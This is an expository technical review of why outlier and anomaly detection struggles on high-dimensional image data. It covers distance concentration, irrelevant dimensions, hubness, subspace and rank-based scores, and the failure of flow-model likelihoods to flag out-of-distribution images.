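# Limits of outlier and anomaly detection in high-dimensional data such as images

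## What an anomaly detector does and how a defence uses it

Anomaly detection finds the inputs that do not belong with the rest. Banks use it on card payments, network operators on traffic, and manufacturers on photographs of their products. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. It uses "outlier" and "novelty" for the same thing, since the methods for finding them are essentially the same. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) quotes an older definition from the statistics literature, which adds the suspicion that a different mechanism produced the observation. The older definition suits a defender better, because a defender usually cares where an input came from.

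An anomaly detector is a program that gives each input an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the input is, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Images are hard for it because a computer stores even a small image as hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each extra number can help reveal an anomaly, but it can also add to the differences between ordinary images. Whether the extra numbers help or hurt detection overall depends on the data and on the score. Olteanu and colleagues collected nearly 500 papers, kept 25 general surveys of good quality, and found that most of the 25 do not discuss how high dimensionality affects detection performance.

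### From an image to a list of numbers

A grey image is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Writing the rows one after another turns the grid into a single list of numbers, called a vector. The length of this list is the dimension of the input. A 28 by 28 grey image has dimension 784. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 image has dimension 3,072 and a 224 by 224 image has dimension 150,528. Each image is a point in a space with that many axes. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

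Images vary less freely than their number of pixels suggests. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a grid of random brightnesses looks like television static, not a picture of an object. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of directions in which the data vary near a point, and it is often far lower than the number of pixels. Olteanu and colleagues hold that any discussion of high dimensionality should distinguish between these two numbers.

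Five public image sets recur in the research:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits.
- FashionMNIST holds 70,000 grey images of clothes, shoes and bags in 10 categories; Xiao (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, gave it the same size and format as MNIST so that researchers could swap one for the other.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes.
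- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds 32 by 32 colour crops of digits from photographs of house fronts.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, holds over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, which networks often take in at 224 by 224 pixels.

A common experiment treats one dataset, such as images of clothes, as normal and another, such as images of digits, as anomalous. Results on small greyscale images like these do not always carry over to colour photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that MNIST behaves differently from CIFAR-10 under attack, and they caution against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone.

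### Fit, score, threshold, act

Nearly all detectors work the same way. The operator fits a description of normal data, scores each new input by how far it departs from that description, and acts on the inputs whose scores exceed a threshold.

The description can be as small as the average image of each class, $\mu_y$ for class $y$. The score of an input $x$ is then its distance from that average, $s(x) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$. The description can also be the whole training set, and the score is then the distance from $x$ to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour in that set. A third option is to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and score $x$ by how much of it lies outside them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) includes all three among the detectors it examines. Other detectors fit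 a probability model, or compare lists of numbers that a trained network computes from the images instead of comparing raw pixels.

Ruff and colleagues put the common idea in probabilistic terms. Let $p^+(x)$ be the density of normal data at $x$, roughly how thickly normal inputs crowd around that point. The anomalies are then the points where the density is at or below some level,

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\},$$

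and the negative logarithm of the density can serve as the score. This only works if normal data crowd into a region that is small compared with the whole space, which they call the concentration assumption. Anomalies need not crowd anywhere. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs, so every practical score is a stand-in for it, and a good part of the trouble in high dimensions comes from poor stand-ins.

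The threshold is a separate decision. A defender can score normal images that were not used in the fitting and set the threshold so that, for instance, 5% of them exceed it. Ruff and colleagues note that a stricter detector, which flags a larger share of inputs, suits tasks where a miss has serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis or fraud detection, but does badly where data arrive in bulk and someone must attend to each alarm. Olteanu and colleagues also mention the number of staff available to investigate alarms. According to *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022), practitioners periodically change the threshold when the data drift or company policy changes. This is one reason to want a detector that gives a score and not just a yes or no, since a new threshold can be applied to existing scores.

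When a detector flags an input, the system needs a way to respond. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list human intervention, a switch to a safe fallback, and updates to the data or the model as responses. They add that these responses shape the architecture of the whole system, which has to route decisions in real time, so engineers can't simply add a detector at the end.

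### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector scores ten images. Six are normal, with scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Four are anomalies, with scores 5, 7, 9 and 10. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal images that it flags. Both change with the threshold:

| Flag scores above | Anomalies flagged | Detection rate | Normal images flagged | False positive rate |
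|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 6.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 8.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |

No threshold gives 100% and 0% together, because the scores overlap.

Researchers often measure a detector's performance with one number that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. With four anomalies and six normal images, there are 24 pairs. The anomaly has the higher score in all but three of them (the anomaly scoring 5 is below the normal images scoring 6 and 8, and the anomaly scoring 7 is below the one scoring 8), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A detector that assigned scores at random would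 get about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC averages performance over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, while a deployed detector runs at only one. It also doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, which affects what share of alarms are false. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety engineers to require a specific false positive rate at a specific detection rate, rather than "a robust detector".

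### Two places to put a detector

A defence can use the detector as an input filter in front of a deployed model. The detector scores each incoming image, passes ordinary images to the model, and diverts flagged ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes a roughly similar commercial system. It checks images of web pages for phishing and sends pages to security analysts when its models' results are uncertain.

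An input filter measures how unusual an image is, not whether the model will misclassify it. A foggy photograph may be unusual, but the model may still classify it correctly. The model can also misclassify an image that is not unusual. Hodge and colleagues describe gaps inside the region that a model supposedly covers, such as a traffic sign that was in the training images but that the model failed to learn. A detector may not flag an image of that sign.

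A defence can also use a detector before training, to remove suspicious examples before the model learns from them. This is called data sanitization. Much training data comes from the outside world, and Koh and colleagues point out that adding harmful examples to it could be as easy for an attacker as creating a new user account. In the version of data sanitization they formalise, the defender fits a detector to the whole training set, discards the highest-scoring examples of each class (perhaps 5%), and trains the model on the rest. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, gives the rationale that harmful examples must differ from the rest to have any effect, so they should stand out.

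A defender can fit an input filter on data collected and checked in advance. In screening, however, the detector learns what is normal from the same data that contains the suspicious examples. Olteanu and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from an earlier survey, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the outliers would be easy to spot if the true model were known, and the model would be easy to estimate if the outliers were removed. Ruff and colleagues observe that the boundary around normal data becomes more distorted as the share of undetected anomalies in the training set grows. Some sanitization methods avoid part of this problem by using a separate set of examples known to be clean, but the defender must first obtain that set.

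The effect of a false positive also depends on how the detector is used. In an input filter, a false positive interrupts a working system. In screening, it discards a legitimate example, which matters little if there are thousands like it but more if it is one of the few pictures of a rare traffic sign.

### Natural faults, unfamiliar objects and chosen inputs

Some anomalies are faults in how a familiar scene was captured. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a camera that starts to produce blurred images, a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates, and heavier rain or fog than the designers anticipated. The objects in the picture and their correct labels stay the same. Local defects in a product, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, also belong in this group. They show up in edges and textures, close to the level of pixels.

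Other anomalies are clear pictures of something the model was not trained on, such as a Chinese traffic sign in the camera image of a car built for the European market. Researchers usually call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data, though many authors also use the term for blur and fog. An out-of-distribution input is "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it does not. For a network trained on FashionMNIST, a new style of coat would be near and a handwritten digit would be far.

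Pixel distance can be a poor way to detect anomalies. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which cats are normal and a dog is the anomaly, but a white cat is closer in pixel values to the dog than to the other cats. A score based on pixel distance would get this case backwards. They conclude that detecting such anomalies depends on finding features that reflect meaning, which is hard without labels.

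The remaining anomalies are inputs that an attacker chose. At deployment, the standard case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Carlini and Wagner contrast it with a natural input, meaning one that somebody created without harmful intent. During training, the counterpart is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts harmful examples into the training set.

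A measured error rate is a less reliable guide to future performance for inputs an attacker chooses than for faults or unfamiliar objects. The weather produces foggy images by the same process whether or not a detector is running, so a detection rate measured on last year's fog is a fair estimate for next year's, provided the climate and the camera stay the same. An attacker, however, selects the input after seeing the detector or guessing how it works, and needs an image that makes the model fail while scoring below the threshold. If the detector in the small example catches 75% of a fixed collection of attacks, the attacker can look for more inputs like the other 25%, so the measured rate describes only that collection and may not hold for later attacks.

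The attacker does not need full access for this. Carlini and Wagner consider attackers who know every parameter of the detector, and attackers who know only its type and train their own copy to practise on. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction for training data. In their view, ordinary detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, for instance from natural noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the harmful examples.

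Inputs chosen by an attacker can also be crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of the phishing detector above, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the images and had not used any optimisation. Because the study covered only samples that the classifier had marked, it reveals little about attacks that went unmarked. It shows, however, that a blurred image can come from a criminal as well as from a dirty lens, and that the pixels may not distinguish the two. The kinds of anomaly differ in the process that produced the input, so a defender needs information from outside the image to tell them apart.

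### What a defender has to settle

The order of the following questions matters, since a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless.

1. What counts as normal, and which kind of anomaly does the defence have to catch?
2. Does any available score separate those anomalies from normal images at this number of dimensions? The candidates are distances between images, probability densities, and features from a trained network.
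3. Where should the threshold go, and how many false alarms can the people or systems behind the detector absorb?
4. If the detector filters inputs, how much of its detection rate survives an attacker who designs inputs to pass it?
5. If the detector screens training data, which harmful examples can an attacker still get through, and how much damage can those do?
6. Given those answers, what may the rest of the system rely on the detector for, and what happens when it misses?

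## Checking whether distance still separates anomalies in many dimensions

The simplest anomaly scores are distances, and they work well in two dimensions. In thousands of dimensions, as with images, the distances between points become nearly equal for many kinds of data. That alone does not stop a detector from working, although a common worry is that no point will stand out. The number of dimensions in which an anomaly differs from normal data matters more.

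### Why distances become nearly equal

Take a query point and a fixed number of data points. Let $D_{\min}$ be the distance from the query to the nearest data point and $D_{\max}$ the distance to the farthest. In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a condition under which these two distances become almost the same as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, write it in terms of the length $\lVert X_d\rVert$ of a random data point, which is its distance from the origin:

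$$\text{if}\quad \lim_{d\to\infty}\operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{\lVert X_d\rVert}{E[\lVert X_d\rVert]}\right)=0,\quad\text{then}\quad \frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\to 0.$$

If distances vary less and less relative to their average as dimensions are added, the relative contrast between the farthest and nearest points shrinks to zero. Dividing each distance by its expected value gives a quantity with mean 1 and, by assumption, a variance that shrinks to zero, so it converges to 1. Since the number of points is fixed, the largest and smallest of these values also converge to 1, and so does their ratio.

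The condition holds for many kinds of data, including data whose coordinates are independent and share one distribution. Beyer and colleagues give further examples with correlated coordinates and unequal variances. The condition fails when every coordinate is a copy of the first, because the points then lie on a line however many coordinates they have.

If each of a point's $d$ coordinates is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its squared length is a sum of $d$ squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length therefore has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, and the length is close to $\sqrt d$.

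| Dimension | Typical length | Standard deviation of length | As a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 7% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.71 | 1.3% |
| 150,528 | 388 | 0.71 | 0.2% |

Nearly all the points lie in a thin shell of radius $\sqrt d$, and two random points are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Almost no points lie near the centre, although the density is highest there, which is a problem for density-based scores. A data poisoner can also exploit the radius, because a harmful example anywhere within that distance of the centre is no farther out than ordinary data.

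The standard deviation in the table does not shrink. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* makes the same point about the theorem, noting that the gap between the nearest and the farthest point grows more slowly than the distances themselves but need not go to zero. A computer can still easily distinguish distances such as 55.4 and 57.

The theorem does not give how quickly the effect grows as dimensions are added, so Beyer and colleagues simulated it with a million points and 1,000 queries. With independent uniform coordinates, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension. This ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in ten dimensions, and only 4 in 20 dimensions.

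Beyer and colleagues found more contrast between near and far points in a set of real images than in independent uniform data with 20 dimensions. They described each of about 13,500 images by a colour histogram of 256 numbers, then compressed each histogram to 64 numbers. Half or more of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour for only 15% of the queries. The researchers still considered the contrast low enough to call for a careful check of whether the nearest images were really similar.

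### A shift in one coordinate and a shift in all of them

The theorem concerns distances from one query to many points of the same distribution, whereas a detector must distinguish normal inputs from inputs from another process. A detector can still work despite the concentration if the distances of normal inputs cluster around one value and those of anomalies around another.

Suppose normal data are Gaussian as above, and the score is the squared distance from the mean. The anomaly is an ordinary point with one coordinate shifted by 5 standard deviations. Anyone looking at that coordinate alone would notice the shift.

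For a normal point the score has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For the anomaly, the shift raises the mean by $5^2=25$ and the variance by 100. Both scores are sums of many terms, so they are roughly normal, and the probability that the anomaly scores higher is

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{4d+100}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The signal stays at 25 at every $d$. The noise, $\sqrt{2d}$, is about 4.5 at 10 dimensions, 78 at 3,072 and 549 at 150,528.

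Suppose instead that every coordinate shifts by 0.5, which is too little to notice in any single coordinate. The signal is then $0.25d$, which grows linearly with dimension, while the noise grows only as $\sqrt d$. The AUROC becomes $\Phi(0.25d/\sqrt{5d})$.

| Dimension | One coordinate shifted by 5, squared distance | One coordinate shifted by 5, that coordinate alone | All coordinates shifted by 0.5, squared distance |
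|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.9998 | 0.87 |
| 3,072 | 0.59 | 0.9998 | nearly 1 |
| 150,528 | 0.51 | 0.9998 | nearly 1 |

As the number of dimensions grows, the same score on the same normal data goes from good to nearly useless for one type of anomaly and from poor to almost perfect for the other. At 3,072 dimensions, a threshold that flags 5% of normal points catches only about 9% of the anomalies with one shifted coordinate. A test on the shifted coordinate alone still separates these anomalies from normal points almost perfectly, so the information is still in the data. The score misses most of them because it also adds up noise from the other 3,071 coordinates, which are irrelevant dimensions where the anomalies look normal.

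Choi and Marron (2019), in *Theory of high-dimensional outliers*, work out the geometry for a related case. Normal points have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. An outlier has a larger variance $\tau$ in a share $p$ of the directions and $\sigma^2$ in the rest. As $d$ grows, the distance between two normal points approaches $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 d}$, and the distance from the outlier to a normal point approaches

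$$\sqrt{\left(2\sigma^2+p(\tau-\sigma^2)\right)d}.$$

If $p$ stays above zero, added dimensions help separate the outlier even when $\tau$ is only slightly larger than $\sigma^2$. If the outlier differs in a fixed number of directions, $p$ goes to zero and the two distances become equal to leading order, unless $\tau$ grows in proportion to $d$.

That last condition is stricter than a detector needs. It requires an outlier to leave the shell by a fixed fraction of the radius, but a detector only needs a gap that is large compared with the spread of the scores. For example, an anomaly at 3,072 dimensions whose squared shifts sum to 200 lies about 57.2 from the centre instead of 55.4. That is only 3% farther out, yet the AUROC is 0.96. For an anomaly in a single coordinate, keeping the AUROC at 0.9 takes a shift of about 12 standard deviations at 3,072 dimensions and about 32 at 150,528. The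 required shift grows slowly, with the fourth root of $d$, but 32 standard deviations is a large shift for one pixel.

### Irrelevant dimensions in simulations

Zimek and colleagues drew the same lesson from simulations with a more elaborate score, the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded the surroundings of its neighbours are. For a point $p$ with $k$ nearest neighbours $o$,

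$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p)=\frac1k\sum_{o}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)},$$

where $\mathrm{lrd}_k$, the local density, is one divided by the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, after some smoothing. A value near 1 means that the point is as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

They drew 100,000 points with every coordinate uniform between 0 and 1, placed one outlier at 0.9 in every dimension, and computed LOF with 50 neighbours at up to 1,000 dimensions. The scores of the ordinary points concentrated, as the theorem predicts, but the outlier stood out more as dimensions increased because each dimension added a little evidence. Then they fixed the dimension at 100 and kept the outlier at 0.9 in only some coordinates, with random values in the others. With too many irrelevant coordinates, the outlier could no longer be distinguished from the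 ordinary points. A Gaussian version, with the outlier at 2 standard deviations, led to the same conclusion.

Squared distance from the centre is a cruder measure than LOF, but it shows roughly how large the effect is. In one dimension, a value of 0.9 is unremarkable, because a fifth of the ordinary points lie at least as far from the centre. An outlier at 0.9 in all 100 dimensions scores about ten standard deviations above the average. If only 10 of the 100 dimensions are relevant, it scores about one standard deviation above, which is well within the normal range.

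Zimek and colleagues conclude that a large share of irrelevant dimensions is a serious problem in high-dimensional data, and that concentration itself is not the main one. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, tested 24 indices used to choose the number of clusters in a dataset, at 5 to 350 dimensions. For well-separated Gaussian clusters, all but one index kept or gained sensitivity as dimensions increased, even though the distances concentrated. This supports Zimek and colleagues only by analogy, because finding clusters is a different task from finding anomalies, but it is evidence against the idea that Euclidean distance stops working past some number of dimensions.

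This suggests that a distance over the whole image tends to miss anomalies that change few pixel values, such as a dead pixel or a small cut in a carpet. It is more likely to detect heavy fog, which changes nearly all of them. This division is only rough because real pixels are not independent, and a change to every pixel may still resemble normal variation, such as an increase in brightness.

### Thresholds and popular neighbours

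Even where distance ranks anomalies above normal inputs, it is hard to choose a cut-off score. For Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions, a distance threshold of 54 flags about 98% of normal points, while a threshold of 57 flags about 1%. In 784 dimensions, where the typical length is 28, a threshold of 57 would never flag anything. Zimek and colleagues note that outlier rankings are often still good when the scores look virtually identical, but that choosing a cut-off by score may then be practically impossible. The defender can avoid this by setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out normal images, but has to reset it whenever the image size, pixel scaling or feature set changes.

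Scores that use nearest neighbours have a further problem in high dimensions, where a few points, called hubs, become neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always five. In 3 dimensions the counts were spread fairly evenly around that average. In 100 dimensions a few hubs had very high counts, and many points had counts at or near zero. For Gaussian data, the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 at 3 dimensions to 2.1 at 20 and 19.2 at 100.

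Hubs arise because a point slightly nearer the centre than average is slightly nearer to all the others. When all distances are almost equal, that small difference is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists. Antihubs, the points that appear on hardly any lists, matter more for detection. Zimek and colleagues warn that antihubs can qualify as distance-based outliers without being unusual in any interesting sense. A detector that scores a point by how few lists include it would raise many false alarms.

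Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the number of dimensions and the skewness of how often points appear in other points' nearest-neighbour lists. But the effect was weaker than expected from the random data, and Zimek and colleagues cite work showing that hubs need not appear in high-dimensional data and can appear in low-dimensional data. A defender who relies on nearest neighbours should count list appearances on the actual data, which takes little extra computation once the detector has found the neighbours.

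### Searching for the dimensions that matter

Even if irrelevant dimensions are the problem, excluding them is difficult because the defender rarely knows which dimensions are relevant, and different anomalies may show up in different ones.

A detector that checks each coordinate separately and flags an input if any is extreme needs little compute, but ordinary inputs also have extreme coordinates. A normal variable falls more than 3 standard deviations from its mean about 0.27% of the time. Zimek and colleagues calculate that a point's probability of staying within 3 standard deviations in every coordinate is 97% at 10 dimensions, 76% at 100 and under 7% at 1,000. At 3,072 it is about 0.02%, so a "3 sigma" rule would flag practically every image.

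To hold the false positive rate at 5%, the cut-off therefore has to rise, but only to about 4.3 standard deviations at 3,072 dimensions and 5.1 at 150,528. It then catches an anomaly with one coordinate shifted by 5 standard deviations about three quarters of the time at 3,072 dimensions and a little under half the time at 150,528. Squared distance, with the same false positive rate, catches about 9% of such anomalies at 3,072 dimensions and 6% at 150,528.

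Many anomalies, however, show only in combinations of coordinates. Two neighbouring pixels may each have an ordinary brightness but differ sharply where normal images have them match. With 3,072 coordinates there are 4.7 million pairs, about 2 quadrillion sets of five, and $2^{3072}$ subsets in total, a number with 925 digits. The main obstacle to searching so many subsets is computing their scores, since the cut-off for flagging an anomaly rises only modestly as more are searched. If each set of five yielded one normally distributed score, a cut-off near 8.5 standard deviations would allow for all of them.

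Zimek and colleagues add two difficulties. First, any point will look like an outlier in some subset of coordinates if enough subsets are tried, so the most extreme result proves nothing without a correction. They advise choosing a few candidate subsets before looking at the point in question. Second, distances grow with the number of dimensions, so a score from ten coordinates can't be compared with a score from two without rescaling. Several published methods skip the rescaling.

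Unlike general tables of data, images usually have related values next to each other, so a detector can restrict its search to small patches. A 32 by 32 image has only 900 positions for a 3 by 3 patch. Searching patches suits local defects, though it does not help detect an anomaly whose parts all look ordinary but are arranged wrongly, such as a traffic sign with the wrong combination of shape and symbol.

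### Intrinsic dimension

The number of pixels is a poor guide to whether distance still separates anomalies. Enlarging every 32 by 32 colour image in a dataset to 224 by 224, by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, raises the dimension from 3,072 to 150,528. This multiplies every squared distance by exactly 49, so the rankings, the relative contrast and the AUROC do not change.

Intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary near a point, is more informative. One way to estimate it is to measure how the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling a small radius around the point doubles the number of neighbours inside it if the data lie along a curve, quadruples the number if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^m$ if they vary in $m$ directions.

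Radovanović and colleagues list such estimates for their datasets. The estimate is 11.8 for 2,000 images of handwritten digits, whether each image is described by 240 pixel values or by 64 computed coefficients, and 9.6 for another collection of 5,620 digits with 64 values each. The skewness of the neighbour counts for these three datasets is between 1.0 and 1.3, whereas random uniform data have a skewness of 1.5 at 20 dimensions and 5.4 at 100 (for slightly shorter neighbour lists). So the digits behave like random data with fewer than 20 dimensions, although each is described by 64 or 240 values.

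These estimates come from small grey digits, which are among the simplest images, so they should not be applied to colour photographs. Beyer and colleagues tried to estimate a related quantity, the fractal dimension, for their colour histograms and a second real dataset. The method worked on artificial data with two underlying dimensions but produced no estimate for the real data, and they concluded that the real data probably were truly high-dimensional.

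Intrinsic dimension does not settle the matter either. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of the 1999 theorem: if the relative variance does not go to zero, and the sample is large enough, the relative contrast does not vanish. They then examined data in which a few hidden factors $y_l$ influence the observed coordinates,

$$x_i=\sum_{l} a_{il}\,y_l+\delta_i,$$

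with independent noise $\delta_i$. Distances do not concentrate as long as the combined contribution of the factors grows at least as fast as the number of dimensions. The number of factors can even grow without limit. What matters is how richly the coordinates correlate with one another.

Overall brightness is an example of such a factor because it changes every pixel. If each pixel is the sum of a shared brightness and its own noise, both with standard deviation 1, the relative variance of the squared distance approaches one half as $d$ grows. For independent pixels it falls as $2/d$. The shared brightness therefore keeps near and far neighbours distinct at any image size.

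Even when distances do not concentrate, they may fail to separate anomalies, because normal data are then widely spread and an anomaly can fall within that spread. With independent pixels, squared distance detected a shift of 0.5 in every pixel almost perfectly at 3,072 dimensions. With shared brightness, the AUROC for the same shift is about 0.54 however many pixels the image has, because the shifted image looks like a normal image that is slightly brighter.

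The opposite case is more favourable. Suppose normal images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions and only 0.1 in the other 3,052, and an anomaly moves by 1 along one of the low-variance directions. Plain squared distance gives an AUROC of about 0.54, because variation in the 20 high-variance directions hides the shift. Removing those 20 directions raises the AUROC to about 0.81. Rescaling every direction by its own spread, as detectors that work on learned features often do, has a similar effect. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps a detector that has learned where normal images vary little, but is of little use to one that adds up raw pixel differences.

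None of these figures can replace a direct check. The defender scores held-out normal images and a sample of the anomalies the defence has to catch, then compares the difference between the two average scores with the spread within each group. If the difference is small relative to the spread, the defender can repeat the comparison on image patches, or after removing the directions in which normal images vary most. A large improvement means that irrelevant dimensions were obscuring the difference. No improvement suggests that the anomalies differ from normal images in ways that normal images also differ from each other, or that pixel values are the wrong way to represent the images.

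### Scores designed for many dimensions

Researchers have proposed many scores that are meant to withstand high dimensions. They do not all address the same problem.

Angle-based outlier detection measures how much the angles at a point vary across pairs of other points. A point in the middle of the data has others on all sides, so the angles vary widely. An outlier has all the others in roughly the same direction, so the angles vary little. Zimek and colleagues describe angles as more stable than distances. The exact method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, but later approximations take only slightly more than linear time. Angles also concentrate, however. When all points are nearly equidistant, any three form a nearly equilateral triangle, with every angle close to 60 degrees. The score also uses all coordinates, so irrelevant ones still add noise.

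Subspace methods are designed to exclude irrelevant dimensions. SOD finds the coordinates in which a point's neighbours agree and measures how far the point deviates from them in those coordinates. HiCS looks for small sets of correlated coordinates and averages LOF scores over them. Both can find outliers that a distance over all coordinates would miss. Zimek and colleagues identify a weakness in each. SOD needs good neighbours to find the right coordinates, but finding those neighbours requires already knowing the coordinates. HiCS combines scores from sets of different sizes without rescaling them. This did no harm in the HiCS experiments because the relevant sets had only two to five coordinates, but it might in images, where a meaningful pattern can involve hundreds of pixels.

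Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, attacks concentration itself. The concentration free outlier factor reverses the usual question about neighbours. It starts from the number of points $N_k(x)$ that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours, and finds how large $k$ must become before a chosen fraction $\varrho$ of all $n$ points includes $x$:

$$\mathrm{CFOF}(x)=\frac{k^*}{n},\quad\text{where } k^* \text{ is the smallest } k \text{ with } \frac{N_k(x)}{n}\ge\varrho.$$

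In Angiulli's example with 14 points, neighbour lists must reach length 10 before the required three points include the most isolated point in their lists (each point counts as its own first neighbour). The score uses ranks instead of distances, so it does not matter that the distances are almost equal. Angiulli proves that the scores stay spread out as the dimension goes to infinity, except for data that by construction contain no outliers. Angiulli also proves that the classic distance-based and density-based scores do concentrate.

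The proof also shows that CFOF cannot recover a signal obscured by irrelevant dimensions. Angiulli finds that when there are many dimensions, and $\varrho$ and the shape of the data distribution are fixed, a point's score depends only on how many standard deviations its squared distance from the mean lies above or below the average. For the anomaly with one coordinate shifted by 5 at 3,072 dimensions, the shift raises that number by about 0.3 on average. CFOF therefore cannot separate this anomaly better than squared distance does, and the AUROC is still at most about 0.59. CFOF makes scores easier to read and threshold, but recovering the signal requires a better description of the image.

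## Scoring an image by its probability density

A distance over raw pixels adds up irrelevant variation, which can hide an anomaly. A probability model fitted to normal images should do better, since it can learn how pixels vary together and in which directions normal images hardly vary. In 1994 Bishop proposed estimating the density $p(x)$ of a neural network's training inputs and making no prediction for an input whose density is too low, because the network has probably seen few examples like it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) recall in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that researchers long thought this unattainable for images, because they could not fit a good enough model. Better models arrived in the 2010s, but they gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than the photographs of animals and vehicles they had been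 trained on.

### How a network computes a density

A density is probability per unit of volume. A region's probability is its average density times its volume, so a region with enormous density can still contain almost no probability if it is small enough.

A normalizing flow is a neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length, and that also works in reverse. Training adjusts $f$ until the lists from training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

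$$p_X(x)=p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first factor is the Gaussian density at $z=f(x)$. The second, the volume term, is the amount by which $f$ multiplies the volume of a small region around $x$. In one dimension, if $f$ doubles distances near $x$, an interval of length 0.01 becomes one of length 0.02. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $f(x)$.

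Glow, the flow in most of the experiments below, builds $f$ from many simple layers. Each layer copies half of the numbers unchanged and feeds them into a small network, whose outputs rescale and shift the other half. The step is reversible because the network's outputs can be recomputed from the copied half, and the logarithm of the volume term is easy to compute from the scale factors.

Researchers usually report densities in bits per dimension,

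$$\mathrm{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and pixel values run from 0 to 255. Lower means more likely. A model that spread its density evenly over all possible images would get 8, because 256 brightness values take 8 bits. The number also has a practical meaning, since a lossless compressor built on the model would need about that many bits for each number in the image.

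### House numbers score as more normal than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow models on several image sets and used each one to score test images from the same set and from others.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
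| CIFAR-10 | images of one constant colour | 0.589 |
| SVHN | SVHN house numbers | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap between the first two rows is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, in favour of SVHN, the wrong data. This is a density ratio of about $10^{994}$. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. Serrà and colleagues found the same with their own Glow model, where using low density as an anomaly score gave an AUROC of 0.083 for SVHN, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

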